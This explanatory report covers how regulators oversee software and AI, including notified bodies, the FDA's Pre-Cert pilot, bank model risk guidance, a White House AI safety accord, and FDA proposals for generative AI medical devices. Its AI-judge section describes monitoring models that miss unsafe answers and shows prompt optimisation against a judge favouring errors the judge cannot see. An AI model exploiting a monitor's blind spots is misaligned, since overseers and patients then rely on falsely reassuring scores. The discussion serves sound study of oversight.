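It is hard to tell whether notified bodies are now strict enough. The Austrian National Public Health Institute counted 989 refused applications, 3% of the total. The most common reasons were that the product was outside the body's authorisation (30%) and that the application was incomplete (25%). Few applications seem to be refused because the product is unsafe. This may be because weak products drop out earlier or improve during the assessment, as some do at the FDA, but a lenient certifier would produce similar figures.

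A notified body could make surprise checks on software much more cheaply than on implants. It could run the version in use at a hospital on labelled scans that the company has never seen. This would reveal dishonest companies as well as honest ones whose products had drifted. However, someone would have to pay for the scans and keep them secret.

Another possible remedy is in the Omnibus, which makes the Commission responsible for the pre-sale assessment of some high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the assignment immediately if it does the job badly. The developer still pays the notified body but no longer chooses it, so the body has less reason to please the developer. The scheme doesn't cover medical devices, and companies would probably object to losing their choice of body while waiting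 times remain so long.

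## Overseeing the developer instead of each product

European notified bodies already judge companies as well as products, and read only a sample of the files for lower-risk devices. A regulator could go further and check thoroughly how a developer works, then let it release most of its products with little or no individual review. If a developer made fifty AI systems, the regulator would assess one company instead of fifty products. The FDA tried this on medical software from 2017 to 2022. US bank supervisors have used a version of it for much longer, on banks that often run hundreds of models each.

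### The FDA's precertification pilot

The FDA launched its Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, in July 2017. More than 100 companies applied, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and the agency picked nine. RAPS lists them as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before putting identical questions to ten or more organisations.

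RAPS reports that an FDA official said the aim was "to replace an episodic oversight model with one that's more continuous". FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes the planned steps. The FDA would appraise the company, then decide whether a particular product needed review before sale. Any such review would be streamlined. Data on the product's performance in use would show whether it was still safe and effective.

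The maker of the hypothetical stroke software, for example, would go through the appraisal once. Its applications for that product and later ones could then leave out most of the usual account of how it writes and tests code.

The appraisal rested on five principles: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. The FDA's final report on the pilot, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), divides the appraisal into 12 elements, such as leadership, risk management, change control and the management of outsourced work. The agency found that it learned less from written procedures alone than from the figures companies use to run their business. It collected 250 such indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version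 after a bad update).

The FDA also saw that companies used these figures differently. Some could show that they followed their documented procedures, while more mature ones could point to times when an indicator had led them to improve a device. The distinction is useful, but complaint counts, like adverse event reports, miss any failure that nobody notices.

### Objections and tests

Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA about the pilot in October 2018 and again a year later. They questioned whether the law allowed the agency to precertify companies and how it would measure something as vague as organisational excellence. Scholars worried about the evidence, and in 2018 Theodore Lee and Aaron Kesselheim weighed the pilot's benefits and risks in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The basic difficulty is that a careful company can still make a product that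 doesn't work. Even if its engineers test every line of code, the stroke software may miss strokes in patients unlike those in the training scans.

The FDA answered in three documents in 2019. It said it would run the pilot under its existing De Novo powers and still put every real application through an ordinary review. This was a good answer for the pilot, since no patient would depend on an untested method, but it did not settle whether the permanent programme would be legal or safe.

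The FDA began with applications it had already decided. Its staff replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal and tested whether a reviewer could still reach a decision. Short summaries worked worst because they left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who had not seen an appraisal. The FDA concluded that reviewers should get either a bare statement that the company had passed or a detailed report. A bare statement saves time but requires the reviewer to take the appraisal on trust, and a detailed report is another long document to read.

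The FDA then asked companies to volunteer new De Novo applications. It planned to compare its ordinary decision on each with a "mock" package that combined an appraisal of the company with a streamlined review. It did not find that this was the best way to test the idea, and its final report gives no figures on how often the two methods agreed.

### Why the pilot ended

The pilot ended in September 2022, and the FDA mostly blamed the law. Few devices were eligible because the pilot was limited to nine companies and the De Novo route. Any special controls the FDA set in the pilot would also have applied to competitors outside it. The FDA could not demand information beyond what the law already required, and although the companies volunteered a good deal, it came in forms that were hard to combine. The agency decided that the approach was impractical under its current powers and that a new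 system would need an act of Congress, so the senators had been right to press it on its legal authority.

Some of the trouble came from the design. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria because the FDA wanted to learn which criteria were useful before choosing them, so the findings were too vague to support a decision on a product.

The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace the review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. This was the most important limit it found, and a change in the law would not remove it. The agency could not yet identify even a group of low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. Nearly all the AI devices it has authorised are moderate-risk, so precertification would have cut paperwork about software development, but the FDA would still have had to check the clinical evidence for each product.

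Silverman, who once ran device compliance at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* for reviving the idea with more support from Congress. The case for a revival is strongest for companies with many products. Suppose, using invented figures, that appraising a company takes 20 weeks of assessors' time and saves four weeks on each product's review. The appraisal breaks even at five products. The six companies with the most AI devices on the FDA's 2024 list had about 240 between them, so appraising those six would save a net total of roughly 840 weeks. But appraising the 228 companies with a single device would take 16 weeks more than it saved for each company, or about 3,650 weeks in total.

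The FDA could offer appraisals only to companies with many products, but that would give the largest companies a faster route to market than their smaller rivals. A company can also change more after certification than an approved version of its software does. Google bought Fitbit in 2021, and Pear Therapeutics went bankrupt in 2023. A regulator that had certified either company would have needed to reassess it, perhaps just as the staff it had interviewed were leaving.

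### How US banks manage their models

For a bank, a model is a method that turns data into a numerical estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. For 15 years the main text on supervising models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new text keeps most of SR 11-7's method but makes it much less demanding.

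The number of models varies widely between banks. A 2024 Risk Management Association (RMA) survey of 100 senior risk managers, mostly in North America, found an average of 175 models per bank. An earlier survey covered in American Banker's *Talent gap poses challenge as banks seek to validate their models* found that some banks used as many as 800. Deloitte (2025) puts the average for large banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa at 365. The highest figure is in *Model Risk*, a benchmarking study by the trade publication Risk.net. It found that one of the largest US banks had between 2,500 and 4,999 models, which is more than the number of AI devices on the FDA's list.

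No outside body approves these models one by one. The bank checks them itself, and supervisors check the bank.

### One model, from inventory to examination

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which of its mortgage borrowers will default. It first enters the model in its inventory, a central record of the models it is using or developing. The entry might give the model's purpose, owner, data, known limits and the date of its last check. An inventory also lets the bank look for risks that several models share. If forty models use the same forecast of house prices, an error in the forecast could make all forty wrong at once. Under both versions of the guidance, banks should consider this combined risk as well as the risk from each model.

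The bank then ranks the model by its importance, or "materiality". Under SR 26-2, materiality depends on the model's purpose and how much business it affects. A model that sets aside money for losses on $20 billion of mortgages would rank near the top, and one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch would rank near the bottom. Banks in the RMA survey divided their models almost evenly among high, moderate and low risk.

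Validators should be independent of the people who built the model. SR 11-7 calls their job "effective challenge" and says it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model lacks the right incentives, and one whom senior managers can ignore lacks influence. SR 26-2 still asks for independence but puts more weight on the rigour of the review than on where the validators sit in the organisation.

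The validators examine the model's design and compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose it predicted that 2% of 10,000 borrowers would default, which is 200 people, and 260 did. If defaults were independent of each other, chance alone would normally move the total by about

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

so an excess of 60 would be strong evidence of an error. But defaults are not independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at the same time. The validators have to judge whether the model is wrong or the year was unusual, and a formula can't decide that for them.

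After the launch, the bank keeps monitoring the model and periodically validates it again. ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, surveyed banks on how they did this before the new guidance came out. More than three-quarters reviewed their most important models every year, and about three in four fully and independently validated them at least every two years. About 30% did not validate their least important models at all. If a review found a severe enough problem, 40% would stop using the model until they had fixed it.

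Validation is expensive, though the surveys measure it in staff rather than dollars. The median bank in RMA's *Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) had two model developers for every validator, so validators made up about a third of the combined staff. In ProSight's survey, 69% of respondents named cost as a barrier to more validation, and 55% named a lack of talent.

Finally, supervisors examine the bank. They have a legal right to its records, and the largest banks deal with teams of examiners all year round. The examiners read the bank's inventory, policies and validation reports, and look closely at a selection of models.

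### What a sample can reveal

An examiner at a bank with 3,000 models might pick 60 and check whether the validators did their work properly. If they did a poor job on 5% of all the models, the chance that at least one of these turns up in the sample is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

How informative a sample is hardly depends on the size of the inventory. Sixty files would tell a reviewer about as much at a bank with 30,000 models as at one with fewer, so sampling is especially attractive when there are many systems.

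However, the sample tests the bank's process rather than its models. If one model contains a disastrous error, the examiner has only a 2% chance of picking it. Ranking the models by importance helps a little. If a third of them are important and the examiner takes 50 of the 60 files from that group, the chance of picking a given important model rises to 5%. The bank's own validators still have to find the error in the other 95% of cases.

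Sampling also tends to miss rare problems. If the validators at a bank with 3,000 models did a poor job on 30 of them, or 1%, a sample of 60 would miss all 30 more than half the time.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts tied to the risk that companies will default. The press called one of its London traders the "London Whale". The case is often summarised as traders modifying a risk model to make the reported risk smaller, as in Osterrieder (2025), but the bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, and a Senate report two months later describe a more complicated case.

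The model estimated value at risk, here the loss that the office was expected to exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office went over its limit for this measure. Later that month, the bank switched to a new model that roughly halved the estimate. In April the bank reported that the office's value at risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

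The specialist who developed the office's new model had never built one like it. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data into them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were, so the positions looked safer.

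JPMorgan had an independent group to review models, much as SR 11-7 recommended. The group approved this model after limited testing, while the office pressed for a quick decision, and missed the error in the formula. Less than a year earlier, SR 11-7 had warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and this model's result brought the office back under its limit. The Senate's investigators also criticised the OCC for being slow to question warning signs in the bank's own reports.

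So a bank can have the right departments and still approve a bad model, because the validators lacked either the time or the standing to refuse. An outside certifier might not have done better under the same pressure. But investigators could trace the failure to a single formula because they could demand the spreadsheets, emails and minutes. In 2013, US and British regulators fined the bank more than $1 billion over the affair. Almost none of this would be possible after a missed stroke at a hospital that kept no record of what the software had flagged.

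### What the 2026 guidance loosened

Banks had reported excessive reviews and overstretched validation teams in Risk.net's study. In response, SR 26-2 lets banks decide that some models are immaterial, and they may only need to list those models and watch for changes. That seems reasonable for a model of branch visits.

Other changes reduce the supervisors' leverage. The new guidance says that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law (KPMG, 2026), but by then the harm may already have happened. The guidance is also meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a small fraction of the country's more than 4,000 banks. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that the agencies withdrew the OCC's handbook for examiners on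 model risk management.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies plan to ask for public comments on how banks should manage them. In ProSight's survey, 59% of institutions list their AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14% a year earlier, but 42% of respondents never validate the systems in it. The most common safeguard is to have a person review the results. Banks have decades of practice in managing many narrow models but have barely begun to apply it to general-purpose ones.

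### The White House accord

In September 2026 six companies that develop AI or supply its chips agreed to a system similar to the banks'. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers.

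Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed on dates. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board review by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have agreed standards to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

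The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. An audit of this kind could show that a company has a working process for stopping a model from breaking into outside systems, but it would not show whether the model reads brain scans correctly, since it is not designed to test that.

### Thousands of small developers

Bank supervision depends on having few firms, repeated contact with them, legal access to their records, and penalties they will take seriously. The table compares the three schemes.

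| | Pre-Cert pilot | Large US banks | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 9 | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | 6 |
| Contact with government | Site visits and remote meetings | Regular examinations, all year at the largest banks | Meetings with a White House task force |
| Access to records | Mostly voluntary | A legal right | No new legal right |
| Penalties | None specific to the pilot | Fines, orders and limits on business | None |

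Only the banks meet all four conditions, and each one gets harder to meet as developers become smaller and more numerous. If one developer made 3,000 AI systems, an examiner could learn a lot about its process from 60 files. If a thousand developers made three systems each, the examiner would have a thousand processes to judge and would learn almost nothing about one developer from another's file. To check them all as thoroughly, the examiner would have to read all 3,000 files. Examining 60 developers at random would give a fair idea of how many are careless, but wouldn't show which of the other 940 are careless.

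A regulator could visit a thousand developers every year with about 18 full-time inspectors. This assumes that two inspectors spend two days at each one, as the FDA did on its early visits to the pilot companies, for a total of 4,000 working days. But the regulator would know each company less well. An examiner who deals with the same bank all year may notice that its best validators have resigned or that a review is being rushed to meet a deadline, whereas an inspector who comes for two days sees a company that has prepared for the visit. Small companies may also have less say over the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the US government met the leading AI companies in August 2026 to discuss the oversight of advanced models, smaller developers were unhappy that the rules remained private.

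A legal right to see a developer's records is of little use if the developer has none. At a company with three employees, the person who built the model probably also tested it, and there may be no validation report. Such a company could hire an outside validator, but at the banks' ratio of one validator to two developers, that would raise its costs considerably. A developer in another country may ignore a request for records.

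Penalties weaken too. Suppose a developer can save $200,000 a year by skipping its tests, and an inspector visits 6% of developers each year and always spots the omission. To make skipping unprofitable, the fine has to be at least

$200,000 / 0.06 ≈ $3.3 million

JPMorgan could easily pay the fine. A company worth $1 million could not, and because it can't lose more than it has, its expected penalty is only $60,000 a year. The regulator would have to inspect at least 20% of such companies each year or require them to carry insurance that covers the fine. Insurers might then do some of the checking, since they would lose money on careless clients.

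Another option is to supervise the buyers. Bank supervisors hold a bank responsible for the models it uses, including those it bought from vendors, so the supervisors don't have to find and inspect every vendor. Hospitals could have the same duty for medical AI, although many small ones lack the staff to test what they buy. Even banks struggle with this. In ProSight's survey, only 2% of respondents thought vendors explained the hidden parts of their models very well or better, and almost half said that at most a tenth of their vendors supplied evidence of independent validation. Yet 96% had not dropped any vendor over such failings in three years, largely because building their own models would cost too much.

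## Documenting a shared base model once: the FDA's master file idea of 2026

Like banks that buy models whose vendors won't explain how they work, medical device makers that build on another company's base model may not know what data the model was trained on, which faults the developer has found, or when the next version will arrive. If fifty device makers use the same model, the FDA has to ask fifty companies about it, and none of them can answer fully.

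In August 2026 the FDA suggested a possible remedy in a 30-page discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The developer could document the model once, in a confidential file that every device maker could cite. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, whereas the stroke product in the earlier examples only reorders a list of scans.

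The FDA issued the paper for discussion, not as guidance or a proposed rule, so it changes no policy. The agency has not settled whether it could adopt the ideas under its current powers. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

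The FDA has almost no past decisions on generative devices to draw on. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, describes one possible precedent. In December 2025 the agency cleared a product from UpDoc in which a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol controls the clinical steps and a clinician supervises.

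### Why a sample of inputs may not be enough

The stroke product accepts one kind of input and gives one of two answers, while a generative device may accept any question, perform several tasks in one conversation, and answer the same question differently on different days.

Consider a symptom checker that holds conversations of ten turns. If the patient's reply at each turn falls into one of only five broad types, there are

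5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million

possible conversations. A test of 3,000 would cover about 0.03% of them. A random sample that small can still give a good estimate of the average error rate, but only if it resembles real use, and nobody knows before launch which conversations patients will start. The dangerous ones may also be rare. A patient who mentions chest pain only in the eighth turn, after seven turns about a sore shoulder, may not be in the sample at all.

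Testing takes more work when a device's answers to the same question vary. If a device gives an unsafe answer to a certain question one time in ten, a tester who asks it once will miss the problem 90% of the time. The tester would have to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Two measures of risk

The FDA would match the amount of evidence to a device's risk, which it proposes to judge on two axes. The first is how independently the device acts. The least independent devices give information, such as a score for future heart disease, without directing anyone to act. Devices at the next level direct a person's action, those above them act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent are fully autonomous. The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output would cause.

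The table uses examples from the paper, as Innolitics reports them.

| What the device does | Milder consequences | More severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a patient | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Starts the orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

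A company can't lower its device's risk just by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction. The FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, because a chat that begins with general information may end with specific advice. Patients may face a higher risk than doctors from the same output because they are less able to check it. Excessive caution also counts as a fault, because a symptom checker that sent everyone to hospital would never miss a heart attack but would fill emergency departments with healthy people.

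In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the two axes to ISO 14971, the risk management standard that device makers already use, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The more independently a device acts, the less chance anyone has to catch a mistake, so the probability of harm rises.

Covington points out that the FDA hasn't explained how the axes relate to the three existing device classes, how much evidence each level of risk would require, or which generative products are medical devices. The last gap may matter most to developers, since a product outside the definition needs no evidence.

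### Examining a device like a doctor

Medical schools and licensing boards test doctors on a range of abilities rather than on every case they will meet, watch trainees at work, and then reassess them from time to time. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach for generative devices, which would begin with benchmarking, or testing on standard sets of questions and cases. The paper lists ten elements in four groups, and a company would choose those that suit its device.

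| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication |
| Generalisability | Consistency when someone repeats or rewords a question, performance for different groups of patients |
| Agentic ability | Planning several steps safely, noticing errors in tools, stopping for a person's approval before an irreversible action |

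Benchmarks can't fully predict how a device will perform in a clinic, so a company would also have to confirm its results under more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five ways to do this, in rising order of rigour:

- **Retrospective evaluation.** The company runs the device on stored information from real patients.
- **Shadow deployment.** The device works on live cases, but nobody treating the patients sees its output, as in Mass General Brigham's silent test of Epic's sepsis model.
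- **Standardised patients.** Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
- **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
- **Prospective study.** The company enrols patients and follows what happens, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Lower-risk devices might need only the first or second. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA may compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician. It has asked the public how large such studies should be.

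Lenz considers benchmarking and confirmation new names for verification and validation, which device makers have always had to do. Lenz also argues that the FDA skipped an earlier question, which is how to write a specification for a device whose outputs vary. A company normally derives its pass marks from a specification of what the device should do.

The comparison with doctors has a more basic weakness. An examiner can test a doctor on a small sample of medicine because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain the treatment of heart failure can almost certainly convert milligrams to micrograms. A language model might explain the treatment well and still make mistakes with the conversion, so a good result on one element is weaker evidence about the others.

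The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of base models, objects to the word "competency" for a related reason. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for tests of the specific tasks in a device's intended use, without implying that the device has general, human-like competence. This would give better evidence about each task, but the maker of a device with hundreds of tasks would again have too much to test.

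### How a master file works

Drug makers have used master files for decades. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a gel capsule maker, which may not want its customers to know its ingredients or methods. The FDA needs this information to assess a drug sold in the capsule, so the capsule maker can send it to the agency in confidence. Suppliers of device components and materials can do the same through the FDA's Device Master File programme.

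For a base model, the process would probably work like this:

1. The developer sends the FDA a file on the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the possible contents, which include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, medical benchmark results, results for different groups of patients, safety guardrails and commitments about updates.
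2. The FDA keeps the file confidential. It doesn't approve the model.
3. A device maker asks the developer for permission to cite the file.
4. The device maker cites the file in its application and adds its own evidence on the finished device.
5. FDA reviewers read the file alongside the application and decide only whether to authorise the device.

A file is therefore not an authorisation, and submitting one would not entitle a company to advertise its model as FDA-approved. The device maker still has to prove that its own product is safe and effective for its intended users in the setting where they will use it.

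Confidentiality protects the developer, but the device maker may never see the file. Suppose the file records that the model sometimes confuses units of measurement. The FDA's reviewer would know this, but a company building a dosing tool on the model might not, and so might not test for it thoroughly. A developer could avoid the problem by giving its customers a version of the file without the trade secrets.

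### Three devices on one base model

Three companies might build on the same base model. One could make a symptom checker for patients with chest pain, another could make software that drafts reports on head scans for radiologists to correct, and the third could make a tool that advises people with diabetes on their insulin dose.

| Evidence | Who produces it | How many times |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture and origin of the training data | Base model developer | Once |
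| Known limitations and failures of the model | Base model developer | Once |
| General medical benchmark results | Base model developer | Once |
| Built-in guardrails and promises about updates | Base model developer | Once |
| Instructions, reference documents and filters added to the model | Each device maker | Three |
| Benchmarking of the finished device | Each device maker | Three |
| Clinical confirmation with the intended users | Each device maker | Three |
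| Monitoring and tests after each update | Each device maker | Three |

The shared evidence is also more useful for some devices than others. Results on written medical questions are some evidence of how well the symptom checker works, but very little evidence of whether the model can read a scan.

Guardrails are even harder to share. Suppose the base model normally refuses to recommend drug doses. The refusal makes the symptom checker safer, but it would make the insulin tool useless, so the third company writes instructions that override it. The developer's account of the guardrail is then wrong for that device, even though it accurately describes the base model.

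### How much work a file would save

The FDA intends to evaluate the finished device and "not the foundation model standing alone". Most of the work therefore falls in the lower half of the table. If reviewing each of the three devices takes ten weeks, and two of those weeks concern only the base model, a file reduces the total from 30 weeks to 26:

2 + 3 × 8 = 26

For a hundred devices the total falls from 1,000 weeks to 802. The saving can never exceed 20%, however many companies share the model.

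The earlier example of a regulator with a hundred systems gave a saving of about a third because it assumed that much more of the work could be shared. If only two weeks per approval and half a week per change can be shared, the five-year total falls from 4,500 weeks to about 3,800, a saving of 15%.

The companies would save even less. Each device would still need its own test cases, because no file on the base model can show how often the insulin tool recommends a dangerous dose.

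A master file would probably be more valuable for its information than for the time it saves. Reviewers who lack one may have to assess a device without knowing how its most important component was trained. A good description of the model's failures could help them ask the right questions and would make reviews of similar devices more consistent.

But filing would be voluntary, and the FDA mentions developers' "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a small part of the market for a large general-purpose model. Its developer may see little reason to describe the training data to a federal agency, especially while courts are still deciding copyright claims over such data. Innolitics hopes that developers will compete for medical customers by offering better documentation. That seems more likely for companies that sell models mainly for medicine. The FDA could strengthen the incentive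 by asking device makers for more evidence when no file exists, but this would penalise them for a decision they don't control.

### When the developer changes the model

A capsule maker's customers can keep a stock of old capsules while they test new ones, but a device maker that uses a base model over the internet may not be able to keep the old version. If the developer replaces the model overnight, every device that depends on it could behave differently, even though the companies that the FDA authorised changed nothing.

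The FDA has asked how device makers should detect such changes and who should check them. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from a note in the device maker's own records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

A device maker's change control plan can't describe a model that another company hasn't built yet, but it could specify the test. The benchmarks a device passed before approval would serve as its baseline, and the company would run them again on each new version. This could take a lot of cases. The patient monitor's update changed 4% of answers and needed about 785 positive cases for a two-point margin. A new base model might change far more. If the old and new versions disagreed on 15% of cases, the same formula gives

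n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.02² = 2,940

All three companies would need such a test, and they might get different results. The update could improve the symptom checker and the scan reports but make the insulin tool worse. The company with the insulin tool would then want to keep the old version, but could do so only if the developer still offered it.

A device maker can ask for a contract that provides a fixed version, advance notice of changes and a guaranteed period in which the old model stays available. Innolitics also recommends running a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. The developer can still eventually retire the old model, and a small company may not get good terms.

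A device maker can avoid the problem by using an open model, which it can download and keep unchanged indefinitely, as NAVER's team could with Gemma. The device maker must then find and fix faults itself, and it can fall behind as better models appear.

### One fault in a hundred devices

Sharing a base model also changes what happens when something goes wrong. Suppose a hundred devices each have a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. The expected number of faulty devices is

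100 × 0.01 = 1

whether the devices fail separately or together. But the range of possible outcomes is completely different.

| Faulty devices in a year | If faults are independent | If all faults come from the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 99% |
| One | 37.0% | 0% |
| 2 to 99 | 26.4% | 0% |
| All 100 | Practically 0% | 1% |

When faults are independent, one or two devices fail in most years, and hospitals can cope. A shared fault makes every device fail at once, on average after decades without a failure. A regulator who looked only at the average number of failures, or at a few quiet years, would see no difference in risk between the two cases.

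A shared fault also defeats the usual precautions. A hospital might keep a second company's symptom checker as a backup. Both products will be faulty in the same year only once in 10,000 years if they fail independently, but once in 100 years if all their faults come from a shared base model. A second opinion has the same weakness, because two products built on one model may well make the same mistake about the same patient.

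Real devices would have some faults that come from the base model and others that come from a company's own instructions or data. A regulator could limit the damage from base model faults by encouraging companies to use different models. If the hundred devices were spread evenly over ten base models, each with a 1% yearly chance of a fault, there would be a 9.6% chance that at least one model failed in a given year, but a single failure would affect only ten devices. This would require ten master files instead of one, and each device would have less shared evidence.

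One advantage of sharing a base model is that a common fault is easier to find and fix. The FDA's adverse event database has no separate field for a device's base model, but master files could partly fill the gap. A developer has to authorise each company that cites its file, so the authorisations would give the FDA a list of devices that depend on the model. If one maker reported a dangerous fault, the agency could quickly warn the others. The list would omit devices from any company that used the model without citing the file.

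### Less proof before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The most important question in the paper may be whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely once it is on sale. The company might rerun its benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for drift.

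Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024. A premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring covers the versions and patients that matter, and can reveal failures nobody predicted. Innolitics has a financial interest in this argument because it sells help with such monitoring, but its point about unpredicted failures is strong for devices that accept any question.

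Monitoring, however, finds failures only after they have affected patients. If a device holds a million conversations a year and one in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, about 100 patients a year receive dangerous advice. Clinicians would have to review about 30,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case. At 1,000 conversations a month, that would take two and a half years, during which about 250 patients would receive dangerous advice. At five minutes per conversation, it would also take 2,500 hours of clinicians' time.

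Reviewing 30,000 simulated conversations before launch would take as long and put nobody at risk, though simulated patients may not behave like real ones. The trade therefore looks most reasonable for devices whose mistakes are mild, frequent enough to notice and easy to reverse. For the insulin tool, the FDA could allow a small launch at a few hospitals and let the company expand only after the tool has a clean record there.

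The FDA may not want to go that far. Lenz points out that existing FDA guidance already lets some questions about effectiveness wait until after approval, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this. Lenz also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to enforce stricter monitoring.

### AI judges

Clinicians can't read a million conversations, so companies increasingly use another AI model to grade them. Under the FDA's paper, an expert adjudicator could be a language model, provided it meets the same standards of independence as a human one. The model must not come from the device maker or the developer of the base model. The FDA has also asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring.

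Innolitics supports the idea because it would save experts time. Clinicians could grade 1,000 reports by hand, use them to prepare an AI judge, and let the judge grade the next 9,000. But the evidence on such judges' accuracy is discouraging.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reviews that evidence. In a test of eight designs, judges were fairly good at noticing added or altered facts in a clinical note, but little better than chance at noticing missing ones. A judge could therefore pass a note that left out the instruction to return to hospital if chest pain came back. In an evaluation of a system that supports decisions about children's care, AI judges told to answer pass or fail passed 89–100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

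The wording of the judge's instructions can greatly affect its results. In an audit of three commercial products that write clinical notes, changing only the instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Human experts are an imperfect standard too. Three urologists who applied the same guidelines to 124 consultations showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

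A judge can agree with doctors on most answers and still miss most of the unsafe ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are unsafe, and the judge passes 90 of those 100 and all the safe ones. It agrees with doctors on 99.1% of answers, but reports a failure rate of 0.1% when the true rate is 1%. If clinicians checked a random 1,000 of the answers it passed, they would find about nine unsafe ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend random checks of this kind because a judge can't refer a case to a doctor if it doesn't detect the problem.

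In the children's care evaluation, panels of different models acting as judges agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians. Even judges from different companies may share errors, as devices built on a common base model may.

The problem gets worse when a company uses the judge's scores to improve its device. If it tries many versions of the device's instructions and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will favour versions whose mistakes the judge misses. In one study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points on the judge's scores, but by only 13.1 points on the scores of a judge from another model family. Correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model that used the prompt.

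Abou Mrad and colleagues would allow AI judges, but they want companies to fix a judge's version and instructions before testing it, report the errors it misses, and have assessors independent of the judge compare any new version of a device with the old one on cases not used in development. This keeps most of the saving in routine monitoring, but deciding whether to release a high-risk update would still take clinicians' time.

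### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice differed widely. The comments came from patients, providers and device companies, Reuter reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

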